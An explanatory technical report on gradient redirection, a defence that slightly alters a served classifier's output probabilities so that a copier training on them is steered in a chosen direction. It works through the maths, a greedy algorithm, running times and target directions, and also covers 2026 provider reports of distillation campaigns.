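# Gradient redirection: defending a model against copying by steering the copier's training

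## How a model is copied through its answers

Gradient redirection is a defence for a company that lets the public query a machine-learning model but keeps the model itself private. The company slightly alters each answer so that training a second model on those answers pushes that model in a direction the company chose. The method comes from Mazeika, Li and Forsyth's *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022).

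Companies commonly sell access to a model through an application programming interface, or API. The customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and the company's servers return the model's output. The customer never sees the model's parameters, the millions of numbers adjusted during training, but can use the inputs and answers to train another model. Researchers call doing this without permission model stealing or model extraction. In this report, the served model is the company's model, the copier is the person or firm collecting its answers, and the copy is the model the copier trains on them. The copier avoids the cost of gathering and labelling data, which can run to millions of dollars. A copy can also help someone find inputs that fool the served model.

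### One photograph and its answer

Suppose the served model labels photographs as cat, dog or truck, and a customer sends a blurry picture of a cat. The model returns a list of three probabilities, called the posterior: 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. A human annotator would normally have supplied only the word "cat", which a computer stores as (1, 0, 0), a one-hot label with all the weight on one entry.

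The posterior carries more information than the one-hot label. It shows that this picture looks much more like a dog than a truck, and a model in training can use that. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attribute the value of distillation partly to these relative similarities between labels, which a one-hot label omits. Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It is called model stealing when the person doing it does not own the teacher.

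Suppose the copy, early in its training, is given the same photograph and assigns 0.40 to cat, 0.40 to dog and 0.20 to truck. The copier usually measures how far this is from the served model's answer with the cross-entropy loss. To compute it, the copier multiplies the logarithm of the copy's probability for each label by the served model's probability, adds up the results and changes the sign. Here the loss is about 0.95. If the copy matched the served model's posterior exactly, the loss would fall to about 0.75, the lowest possible value for this answer.

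The copier lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The copier computes the gradient and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, which is called the update gradient. One photograph changes the copy very slightly, so the copier repeats the step over many thousands of photographs and goes through the whole collection many times.

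### The Knockoff Nets attack

The standard method for copying an image classifier comes from *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018). The copier does not need to know the served model's architecture, its training data, or what its labels mean.

The copier first picks a large collection of photographs to send. Orekondy and colleagues used either the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, a public research collection with a thousand categories, or about 550,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In the simplest version, the copier draws images from the collection at random. A more elaborate version uses the answers so far to learn which kinds of image are worth sending, for instance by favouring those on which the served model is confident. This can save many queries when the collection includes the served model's training images. In one such case, a bird classifier, it needed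 10,000 queries to match the accuracy that random choice reached with 60,000. It helped much less with unrelated collections.

The copier then sends the images and stores each one with the posterior that comes back. Finally, the copier takes an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet classification and trains it on the stored pairs by minimising cross-entropy. A company distilling its own model has the original training images, their true labels and the teacher's raw internal scores, while the copier has only the posteriors.

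Orekondy and colleagues tried the attack on four served models, which recognised general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and the severity of an eye disease. With 60,000 random queries from unrelated collections, the copies reached between 81 and 96% of the served models' accuracy. Only about 1% of the 200 bird species had a matching category in ImageNet, so most of the stored pairs contained an image that showed none of those species. The copy still classified 68.0% of real bird photographs correctly, compared with 76.5% for the served model. Evidently, the posteriors on irrelevant images reveal a lot about how the served model distinguishes images. The group also copied a commercial service that describes faces, spending about $30 on queries. The copy reached 76 to 82% of the service's accuracy. The service labelled the test images, and the researchers then checked the labels by hand.

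The attack has lasted. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two extraction attacks.

### Why the answer controls the update

Write f(x; θ)ᵢ for the probability that the copy, with parameters θ, gives to label i when it sees image x. Write y for the posterior that the copier received, with one entry yᵢ for each label. The cross-entropy loss on this one example is

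H(y, f(x; θ)) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log f(x; θ)ᵢ

The copier moves θ along the negative gradient of this loss. The numbers yᵢ came from the company's server and stay fixed however θ changes, so they act as constants when one takes the derivative:

−∇H(y, f(x; θ)) = Σᵢ yᵢ ∇log f(x; θ)ᵢ = yᵀG

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. G is a table with one row per label and one column per parameter. Row i is the direction in which the copy's parameters would have to move to raise the logarithm of its probability for label i fastest. The update gradient is therefore a blend of these rows, and the posterior supplies the proportions. The expression yᵀG, "y transposed times G", is shorthand for that blend.

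A toy copy illustrates the arithmetic for the cat photograph. It has only three parameters, a raw score for each label, which the softmax formula converts into its current probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. G then has these rows:

| Label | Posterior received | Push on cat score | Push on dog score | Push on truck score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Dog | 0.25 | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
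| Truck | 0.05 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| Weighted sum | | +0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The update correctly raises the cat score and lowers the other two. Suppose the company moves 0.10 of probability from cat to truck before replying, so the customer receives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. "Cat" is still clearly the most likely label, so a customer who wants only the label is unaffected. But the weighted sum becomes +0.20, −0.15 and −0.05, so the update raises the copy's cat score by less and lowers its truck score by less.

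In a toy example this small, the update changes by exactly as much as the answer. A real network has millions of parameters, and its rows can differ greatly in length and direction, so moving 0.10 between one pair of labels may affect the copy far more than moving it between another pair. Gradient redirection finds the most useful change to the answer within a fixed limit.

The company controls only the proportions of the blend, however. These cannot be negative and must sum to one, so the update is always a weighted average of the rows of G, and most directions in a space of millions of dimensions are out of reach. The rows depend on the copy's current parameters, which the company cannot see because they are on the copier's computers. The identity also applies only if the copier trains on the posterior as delivered. If the copier first reduces it to its top label, the update depends on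 that label instead of y.

### Two kinds of copier

How well copying works depends partly on the queries available to the copier. Owners usually keep their training data private, so a copier must find or make substitutes. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish between a distribution-aware copier, who sends images similar in content to the served model's training data, and a knowledge-limited copier, who sends images from unrelated categories. Both use the random version of the Knockoff Nets method, choosing all their queries beforehand and sending them in no particular order. Mazeika and colleagues leave out copiers who adapt their queries as they go, reasoning that a company can sometimes detect such patterns by monitoring.

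The researchers tested both copiers on three standard collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold small pictures in ten and a hundred categories, and CUB200, which holds photographs of 200 bird species. The knowledge-limited copier attacked the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 images and vice versa, and attacked the bird model with Caltech-256, a collection of general objects. For the distribution-aware copier, the researchers used images from the ImageNet categories that overlapped with each task, about 184,000, 162,000 and 30,000 images respectively. With no defence in place, these were the accuracies on the served model's test images:

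| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served model | 94.0% | 75.0% | 81.4% |
| Distribution-aware copy | 91.0% | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| Knowledge-limited copy | 89.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% |

The ten-category model is easy to copy, and either copier gets within about four points of its accuracy. The other two models are harder to copy. The better copy of the bird model keeps only 73% of the original's accuracy, compared with 89% in *Knockoff Nets*. The earlier attack used twice as many queries, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The gap between distribution-aware and knowledge-limited attacks is nine points on CIFAR-100 but about one point on the other two tasks, so Mazeika and colleagues' description of distribution-aware attacks as far more effective fits only CIFAR-100.

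The original attack, Knockoff Nets, always started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), Atli and colleagues retested the attack and found that it performed well across different architectures, provided that both the served model and the copy started from pretrained networks. Mazeika and colleagues trained all their CIFAR networks from scratch, and the CIFAR-10 copies still came close to the original. Pretraining therefore helps, but the copier can do without it, at least on an easy task.

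### The defender's dilemma

The obvious defense is to return less information, such as only the top label, only the top few probabilities, or rounded probabilities. Orekondy and colleagues tested these options on their classifier with 256 labels. A copy that saw only the top label kept 76 to 84% of the original accuracy. With the top two probabilities it kept 91%, and with the top five 96%. With probabilities rounded to two decimal places, it kept 99%. Withholding information has a real effect only when the company returns just the top label, and even then the copier gets a usable model.

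If an API returns only labels, honest customers lose probabilities they may need. For example, a firm that sorts photographs automatically might want a person to look at every picture whose top probability falls below 0.8, but it can't pick out those pictures from labels alone. Outside researchers can no longer check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Mazeika and colleagues worried about both losses and pointed out that in 2022 two text-generation services, the OpenAI API and AI21 Studio, already returned only 2% and 0.03% of the available posterior values, respectively.

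A copier who sends ordinary-looking pictures in random order looks like a customer, and the company may not know that anyone is copying its model. So it can't escape the dilemma by treating copiers and customers differently. A defence that changes the answers must change them for everyone, which is why Mazeika and colleagues judge a defence by both the damage to the copy and the change in what honest users receive.

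### What providers do, and what they allege

Most public concern about copying in 2026 is about language models, whose answers are text. The same identity applies to them. At each step, a language model computes a posterior over tens of thousands of words and word fragments and picks one. A copier who trains on the text treats each choice as a one-hot label, and the provider controls that choice.

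Providers have so far relied mainly on measures that leave the text unchanged. Libon and colleagues list rate limits on queries, monitoring for coordinated accounts, and terms of service that providers can enforce in court. Many providers have also restricted access to the probabilities behind each word, which were once widely available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before its final answer. Reasoning is especially valuable to a copier because the copy can learn from it how to break a problem down, as well as what the answer is. Like a truncated posterior, a summary protects the model by giving every user less information.

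All three companies have publicly alleged large-scale copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. By October the company had named seven laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. By comparison, the main Knockoff Nets experiments used 60,000 queries.

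Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes the attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world, and describes one campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work and was using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences. In September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted another campaign, involving more than 15,000 users, and linked the core of it to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports the announcement and Moonshot's denial that it developed its models through distillation.

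These are the companies' own accounts. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms, but it has not released the records. It also uses the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The claim that someone is sending a great many suspicious queries seems well supported, since three competitors report it separately. It is much harder to judge from outside how much those queries contributed to any particular model.

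These measures can work, but they can also inconvenience legitimate users. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic claims that its newer defences have cut extraction by 90 to 99%, but concedes that some developers had to rebuild their integrations and that its filters may block under 0.1% of legitimate requests. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

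Two of the companies also mention a different type of defence. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for customers. Google refers to real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance". Neither announcement explains the technique, but the aim is the same as Mazeika and colleagues had for image classifiers, which was to keep answering queries while making the answers bad to learn from.

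## Computing the altered answer

To alter an answer, the company first scores each label by how far probability placed on it would push the copy in the chosen direction. It then moves a limited amount of probability from the lowest-scoring labels to the highest-scoring one. In practice, the company can't see the copy's parameters, so it uses a stand-in network, the surrogate. Mazeika and colleagues first set out the problem as if the company could see those parameters, which makes the mathematics easiest to follow.

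### Scoring each label

The company begins with a target direction z, a list with one number for each of the copy's parameters. To find out how far an update gradient carries the copy along z, it multiplies the gradient and z entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum, called the inner product, is positive if the copier's next training step moves the copy towards z and negative if the step moves it away. If z is the direction in which some measure of the copy's error rises fastest, the inner product also predicts how much a small step will raise that error.

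In the toy example of the cat photograph, suppose the company wants to lower the copy's cat score and raise its truck score, so z = (−1, 0, 1). The honest answer of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 produced an update of +0.30, −0.15 and −0.15, whose inner product with z is −0.30 + 0 − 0.15 = −0.45. The honest answer therefore pushes the copy away from z, as expected for a picture of a cat.

The company gets the same total if it takes the inner product of z with each row of the table G before blending the rows. The cat row (+0.60, −0.40, −0.20) gives −0.80, the dog row gives +0.20 and the truck row gives +1.20. These three numbers form the value vector, written Gz. Their sum, weighted by the honest answer, is 0.70 × (−0.80) + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.20 = −0.45.

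The second order is much more convenient, because the value vector has only one number per label, even when the copy has millions of parameters. The vector also shows how any change to the answer will affect the inner product. Moving 0.10 of probability from cat to truck raises the inner product by 0.10 × (1.20 + 0.80) = 0.20, while moving the same amount from dog to truck raises it by only 0.10.

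Because the copy's probabilities always sum to one, the average of the values, weighted by the copy's current probabilities, is exactly zero. In the toy example, 0.40 × (−0.80) + 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 1.20 = 0. So unless all the values are zero, some labels have positive values and others negative ones, and the company can gain something by moving probability between them. The values are all zero only if moving along z leaves the copy's probabilities for this photograph unchanged, at least initially, as when it raises all three raw scores by the same amount.

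### The optimisation problem

Write ỹ for the altered posterior and y for the original. For each query, the company wants to solve this problem:

maximise ỹᵀGz

subject to

- Σᵢ ỹᵢ = 1
- ỹᵢ ≥ 0 for every label i
- Σᵢ |ỹᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε

The first two conditions ensure that the customer still receives a proper list of probabilities. The last one limits the damage to honest users. The sum on its left is the ℓ1 distance between the two posteriors, and ε is the perturbation budget. Any probability the company moves counts twice towards this distance, because one label loses it and another gains it. A budget of ε therefore lets the company move at most ε/2 in total, so no single probability can change by more than that. The distance between two posteriors is at most 2, which happens when no label has a nonzero probability in both, so Mazeika and colleagues consider budgets of at least 0 and less than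 2.

This is a linear programme, meaning a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the conditions are linear in the unknowns. A standard trick replaces the absolute values in the last condition with linear conditions. It adds an unknown ℓᵢ for each label and requires it to be at least as large as both ỹᵢ − yᵢ and yᵢ − ỹᵢ. Then ℓᵢ can't be smaller than the absolute change, and the budget becomes a limit on the sum of the ℓᵢ. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) uses this trick on mathematically the same problem.

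The company could in principle solve the problem with a general solver for linear programmes, but it has to solve a new problem for every query, and a language model has tens of thousands of labels. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that, with that many labels, the table of constraints for a single query would take up more than 10 gigabytes.

That estimate applies to a solver that stores every entry of the table. Nearly all the entries are zero, since most constraints involve only one or two unknowns, and a solver that stores only the nonzero entries would need a few megabytes. Time is the more serious obstacle. Ho and colleagues give a worst-case bound on a general solver's running time that grows as the number of labels to the power 4.5, so doubling the number of labels multiplies the bound by about 23. A method designed for this problem takes only slightly more than twice as long when the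 number of labels doubles.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on problems from robust planning. A planner there has only estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state, and it prepares for the worst set of probabilities within a given ℓ1 distance of those estimates. Reversing the signs of the values turns this minimisation into the company's maximisation. The tests compared the method with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, over 200 rounds of calculation, each involving a separate linear programme for every combination of state and action. In a stock-control problem with 500 states, Gurobi took 583 seconds and the specialised method took 0.36 seconds. With 1,000 states, the specialised method took 20 seconds, while Gurobi had not finished after 10,000 seconds. The specialised method was only about 7 to 50 times faster on the problem of balancing a pole on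 a cart, where each action can lead to only a few states.

Tailored methods are still faster than general solvers. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) find them several orders of magnitude faster than commercial software on a harder, related problem in which several sets of probabilities share one budget.

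### The greedy algorithm

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that the problem resembles the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone has a bag that holds a fixed weight and powders of different value per kilogram. To maximize the bag's value, they take as much as possible of the most valuable powder, then the next most valuable, until the bag is full. This algorithm is called greedy because it takes the best available option at each step and never revises a choice.

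In gradient redirection, the limited resource is the ε/2 of probability that the company may move. The gain per unit moved is the value of the label that receives it minus the value of the label that gives it up. The receiver should therefore always be the label with the highest value, and the givers should be the labels with the lowest. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Sort the labels by their values in Gz.
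2. Add ε/2 to the probability of the label with the highest value, or raise it to 1 if adding ε/2 would take it past 1.
3. Go to the label with the lowest value and take away ε/2, or all it has if it has less.
4. If some of the ε/2 is still to be removed, go on to the label with the next lowest value, and continue until the probabilities again sum to one.

Suppose the served model now has a fourth label, ship, and returns y = (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03) for cat, dog, truck and ship. The company has computed the value vector Gz = (0.5, −1, 3, −2). The unaltered answer y scores 0.70 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 1 + 0.07 × 3 − 0.03 × 2 = 0.30.

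With ε = 0.2, the company can move 0.10 of probability. Truck has the highest value, so its probability rises from 0.07 to 0.17. Ship has the lowest value, but its probability is only 0.03, so the company reduces it to 0 and still has 0.07 to remove. Dog has the next lowest value, so it falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Cat stays at 0.70. The altered posterior is (0.70, 0.13, 0.17, 0), and its score is 0.35 − 0.13 + 0.51 = 0.73. The changes are 0, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.03, which add up to 0.2.

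With ε = 1.2, the company can move 0.60 of the probability, which raises truck to 0.67. Ship and dog drop to zero, supplying 0.03 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.37 comes from cat. The result is (0.33, 0, 0.67, 0).

| Label | Value in Gz | Original | Altered, ε = 0.2 | Altered, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Dog | −1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Truck | 3 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
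| Ship | −2 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.30 | 0.73 | 2.175 |

The larger budget steers the copy's training much more strongly, but the customer now gets an answer that rates "truck" as the most likely label for a picture of a cat. In this example, the top label changes once ε passes 0.86. The optimisation problem allows this because it limits only the total change.

As the budget grows, further increases add less to the score. Moving probability to truck adds 5 per unit from ship, 4 from dog, and only 2.5 from cat. The first 0.10 moved adds 0.43 to the score, while each 0.10 taken from cat adds 0.25. This always happens because the algorithm first takes probability from the labels where moving it adds the most. The order in which labels lose probability doesn't depend on ε, so the company can see the whole trade-off from a single sort. Ho and colleagues use the same fact to trace the best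 answer through every possible budget.

The greedy algorithm in the example also has the side effect of setting the probability of ship to exactly zero, whereas the softmax formula gives every label a positive probability. In a model with thousands of labels, most with tiny probabilities, even a modest budget could reduce many of those probabilities to zero. The zeros would be easy to notice if the company returned probabilities to many decimal places.

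### An older algorithm in a new place

The greedy step was in use before it was applied against copying. Ho and colleagues credit Iyengar (2005) and Petrik and Subramanian (2014) with fast algorithms for the same problem in robust planning. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a closely related method encourages exploration by assuming the most favourable probabilities consistent with the program's experience. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) sets out almost exactly the four steps above for this purpose and describes them as very similar to a procedure in UCRL2, an algorithm Jaksch and colleagues published in 2010. *Optimal Network Control in Partially-Controllable Networks* (2019) also uses a greedy step that moves as much probability as possible to the state with the largest value.

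Mazeika and colleagues cite only the knapsack problem as a precedent, but earlier work had already found their algorithm, which gives it independent support. They contribute the use of the algorithm to steer a copier's training and a way to obtain the values with little computation.

The simple algorithm would no longer be reliable if the company decided that some changes hurt customers more than others and weighted them accordingly. It might, for example, count a change to cat or dog at twice the rate of a change to truck or ship. In their earlier work, Ho and colleagues give a four-state example with unequal weights where the states that receive probability vary with the budget, and one state first receives probability and later loses it. Their method handles such cases and remains fast as long as there are only a few different weights.

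### Why no other answer scores higher

Greedy algorithms often give good but imperfect results, so Mazeika and colleagues give a three-part proof that this one always finds the highest possible score.

The first is the greedy choice property, meaning that an optimal answer must treat the best and worst labels as the algorithm does. Suppose an answer raises truck by 0.06 and cat by 0.04. Shifting the 0.04 from cat to truck leaves the ℓ1 distance unchanged and raises the score, because truck has the higher value, so the original answer was not optimal. The same argument applies to the reductions. If an answer takes probability from dog while ship still has some, taking it from ship instead leaves the distance unchanged and raises the score. If the lowest-valued label has more than ε/2 to give, the optimal answer therefore changes only the best and worst labels.

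The second part, optimal substructure, covers the case where the lowest-valued label's probability reaches zero before the budget is used up. The company can then cross that label off and solve the same kind of problem with one label fewer. In the example with ε = 0.2, crossing off ship leaves original probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.07, which sum to 0.97. The 0.03 already removed, called λ, counts against the budget, leaving ε/2 − λ = 0.07 to remove. The best answer to the smaller problem must also be best for the full one. If the smaller problem had a better answer, putting ship back with a probability of zero would give a better answer to the full problem too.

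Induction then combines the steps. It starts from the last label the algorithm processes, dog in this example, where the greedy choice property determines the rest of the answer. It then works backwards, restoring one crossed-off label at a time, until it reaches the original problem.

As written, the argument assumes that no two labels have the same value. If truck and cat tied for the highest value, sharing the extra probability between them would score just as well as giving it all to truck. The greedy answer would still be optimal, but not the only optimal one.

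The running time depends mainly on the sort. Sorting n labels takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, and the rest of the algorithm goes through the list at most once. With 50,000 labels, that is around a million simple operations, which a modern processor can do in a few thousandths of a second. Ho and colleagues point out that their version of the problem doesn't need a full sort. A selection method that only separates the lowest values from the others would take time proportional to n.

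The guarantee covers only a single query and a single training step. It concerns how far the copy moves along z, which may or may not do much harm to the copy's accuracy. The score depends on the length of the update gradient as well as its direction, so an altered answer could score highly mainly by making the update longer. To check for this, Mazeika and colleagues compared their method with Maximizing Angular Deviation (MAD), a 2020 defence designed to turn the update gradient as far as possible from its true direction. They set z to point directly away from the honest update. Gradient redirection did better than MAD on the inner product, as expected, and also on the angle, which only MAD was designed to maximise. MAD searches for its answer with a rule of thumb that can miss the best one.

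### Finding the values without building G

So far we have assumed that the company has the value vector. The company could compute it directly by building the table G and multiplying it by z, but G is enormous. For the bird classifier, Mazeika and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard network with about 24 million parameters. With 200 species, G would hold nearly five billion numbers for each photograph, or about 19 gigabytes at the usual precision.

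Building it would also be slow. A network computes its answer in a forward pass, in which the input goes through the layers in order. To find a gradient, software then works through the layers in reverse, which is called backpropagation or a backward pass. One backward pass gives the gradient of one number with respect to all the parameters. Each row of G is the gradient of a different number, so the full table needs n backward passes, which is 200 for each bird photograph and tens of thousands for each word from a language model.

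The greedy algorithm never uses G on its own, however. It needs only the n numbers in Gz, and the company can get all of them at once by backpropagating twice. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and form the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢ log f(x; θ)ᵢ, where the weights w are for the moment free variables. Setting them equal to y is convenient.
2. Backpropagate once to get the gradient of this sum with respect to the parameters θ. By the identity behind the copier's update, this gradient is wᵀG.
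3. Take the inner product of that gradient with z. The result is the single number wᵀGz.
4. Backpropagate again, this time asking how the single number changes with each weight wᵢ. The answer for label i is the i-th entry of Gz.

The last step works because wᵀGz is the sum of each weight times the corresponding value in Gz. In the toy example it equals −0.80w₁ + 0.20w₂ + 1.20w₃. Its rates of change with respect to the three weights are −0.80, 0.20 and 1.20, the values found earlier from the rows of G. These rates don't depend on the weights the company starts with.

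This technique is called double backpropagation. The first backward pass is a sequence of ordinary multiplications and additions, so the software can record it and differentiate through it like any other calculation. Common machine-learning frameworks support this. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes beyond the one that computes the network's output, with one for the first backward pass and two for the second. This count is rough, since programmers often count one backward pass as two forward passes. The number of passes doesn't grow with the number of labels.

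If z is the same for every photograph, the company can also process many queries together. It adds up their weighted sums, runs the two backward passes once for the whole batch, and gets a separate value vector for each photograph. The results are the same as handling the queries one by one.

The value of a label is also the rate at which the copy's log-probability for that label would rise if its parameters moved along z. So the company could approximate the values by keeping a second version of the network with its parameters shifted slightly along z. It would run the photograph through both versions and divide the change in each label's log-probability by the size of the shift. This takes two forward passes and no backward ones. The shift has to be small enough for the approximation to be accurate but large enough that rounding errors don't swamp the differences.

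### Running times

Mazeika and colleagues timed their complete defence, GRAD², which combines gradient redirection with a trained surrogate and one fixed target direction. They compared it with MAD on an NVIDIA A40, a graphics processor made for data centres. These are the average times to produce one altered posterior:

| Task | Labels | MAD | GRAD² | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.15 s | 0.04 s | 3.75 times |
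| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.21 s | 0.28 s | 4.32 times |
| CUB200 | 200 | 2.66 s | 0.42 s | 6.33 times |

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Isolation and Induction* why MAD is slow. MAD's official code runs one backward pass per label to build G, then searches for a good posterior by trial. It can't do either step for several queries at once, so a batch of 128 photographs takes about 128 times as much of this extra work as one photograph. Guo and colleagues did not time GRAD².

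GRAD² is clearly faster than MAD on all three tasks, but its time grows unexpectedly with the number of labels. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks have the same design apart from the final layer, so a method that needs a fixed number of passes should take almost the same time on both. GRAD² takes 0.04 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 seconds on CIFAR-100, a sevenfold increase that is nearly as steep as MAD's eightfold one. Mazeika and colleagues do not comment on this. Sorting a hundred numbers is too fast to explain the increase, so some part of their code most likely handles the labels one at a time. A better implementation might fix this, but they timed at most 200 labels, so their measurements don't confirm that the method stays fast with tens of thousands.

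Even a perfect implementation would noticeably increase the company's computing costs. Producing the honest answer takes one forward pass through the served model. Altering it takes another pass through the surrogate, plus double backpropagation, which is equivalent to about three more. If the surrogate is as large as the served model, as it was in the CIFAR experiments, each protected answer takes roughly five times as much computation as an unprotected one. The company has to do this extra computation for every customer. A smaller surrogate would reduce it, provided that answers designed for that surrogate still push the real copy in the intended direction.

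## Choosing the direction of the push

The greedy algorithm accepts any target direction z, so the company has to choose which way to push the copy. Mazeika and colleagues tried pushing it against what it would learn from each photograph, in the same direction for every photograph, and towards a secret response that the company could later look for in a suspected copy.

### Against the honest update

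The most obvious choice is to point z directly away from the honest update by setting z = ∇H(y, h(x; θₕ)), where h is the surrogate and θₕ its parameters. The loss on the honest answer rises fastest in this direction, so a step along it makes the copy worse at reproducing that answer. MAD is designed to do much the same.

The problem arises when the copier trains on many photographs, because each one has its own z. The toy copy again assigns probabilities of 0.40 to cat, 0.40 to dog and 0.20 to truck, but the copier now sends two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog. The served model's unaltered answers are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for the cat and (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) for the dog. With ε = 0.2, the company can move 0.10 of probability in each answer.

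For the cat picture, the honest update is +0.30 for cat, −0.20 for dog and −0.10 for truck, so z is (−0.30, +0.20, +0.10). The value vector is (−0.28, 0.22, 0.12), so the company moves 0.10 from cat to dog. For the dog picture, the cat and dog values are swapped, so the company moves 0.10 from dog to cat.

| | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update, cat picture | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
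| Honest update, dog picture | −0.20 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Honest total | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Effect of altering the cat answer | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Effect of altering the dog answer | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total with both answers altered | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |

Each alteration is the best possible one for its own photograph, but together they cancel out, leaving the copy exactly where unaltered answers would have taken it. In a real network, they would not cancel completely. The parameters respond to what is in the picture, so the wrong answers for cats and for dogs partly affect different parameters.

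There is also a more general reason to expect cancelling. If the company could add exactly −c times the honest update to every update, for some small number c, the copier's total update would be 1 − c times the honest total, which amounts to training with slightly smaller steps. Late in training, when the honest updates from different photographs nearly balance one another, the pushes would nearly balance too. The company can't do this exactly because it controls only a few proportions per answer, so its pushes do some harm, largely because of this mismatch.

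### The same push on every query

The pushes add up if z is the same for every photograph. With z = (−1, 0, 1), as in the earlier example, the company moves 0.10 from cat to truck in both answers. This changes the total update by −0.20 for cat and +0.20 for truck, making it (−0.10, +0.10, 0). The copier now lowers the cat score, although one of the two photographs shows a cat.

Mazeika and colleagues call this a coordinated defence. In GRAD², z is the all-ones vector, which has a 1 for every parameter, so the company tries to push all the copy's parameters upwards at once. They compared this with pushing in the direction opposite to the honest update, which disturbs each training step most, and kept the rest of the defence the same. The all-ones vector did more damage by the end of training, by what they call a substantial margin.

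However, the comparison involves only these two directions, so it can't separate the benefit of using a fixed direction from any benefit specific to all-ones. Comparing all-ones with a fixed but randomly chosen z would have helped.

It is also unclear why all-ones works. Mazeika and colleagues describe it only as an "unhelpful direction". It isn't the gradient of any measure of error, and there is no mathematical guarantee that raising every parameter by the same amount makes a network classify worse. The direction also has no obvious shared meaning across two networks. The millionth parameter may help to detect fur in the surrogate but do something unrelated in the copy, which started from different random numbers. Raising every parameter slightly could push the surrogate towards "truck" for a given photograph and the copy towards "dog", in which case the company would alter its answer without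 gaining anything.

The last layer of a classifier usually computes each label's raw score as a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Adding the same amount to all those weights and constants raises every raw score equally, which, as in the toy copy, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The last layer therefore adds nothing to the value vector, and the whole effect must come from the earlier layers.

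The other fact is that all-ones stays the same when the units within a layer are reordered. Shuffling the units, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, but it scrambles most directions in parameter space. The company can therefore specify all-ones without knowing how the copy has arranged its units, which may partly explain why the push carries over. It can't fully explain it, because independently trained networks differ in more than the order of their units. Mazeika and colleagues measured a push in the copy along all-ones, and the defence held up against a copy with a different architecture, so the surrogate and the copy evidently share something, though nobody has yet shown what.

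### A secret response

A company might prefer to prove that a suspected model is a copy of its own. To do this, it can plant a watermark, an unusual response that an independently developed model would be unlikely to give. In 2021, Szyller and colleagues proposed returning wrong answers to a small share of queries and later checking whether a suspected model repeats them. However, the copier has all the queries and answers in its training data and could look for the odd ones.

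Gradient redirection offers a way to plant a response to a photograph that the copier has never seen. The company picks a secret image x_w and a secret label y_w, and sets

z = −∇H(y_w, f(x_w; θ))

This is the update that the copy would make if it trained on the secret pair directly. The value of label i for a customer's photograph x then measures how much training the copy to answer i on x would also raise its probability of answering y_w on x_w. Suppose the secret pair is a particular picture of a frog with the label "truck", and a customer sends a picture of a green car. The two pictures share some features, so putting slightly more probability on "truck" in the answer for the car would make a copy trained on that answer slightly more likely to call the frog a truck. These small effects can add up over thousands of queries.

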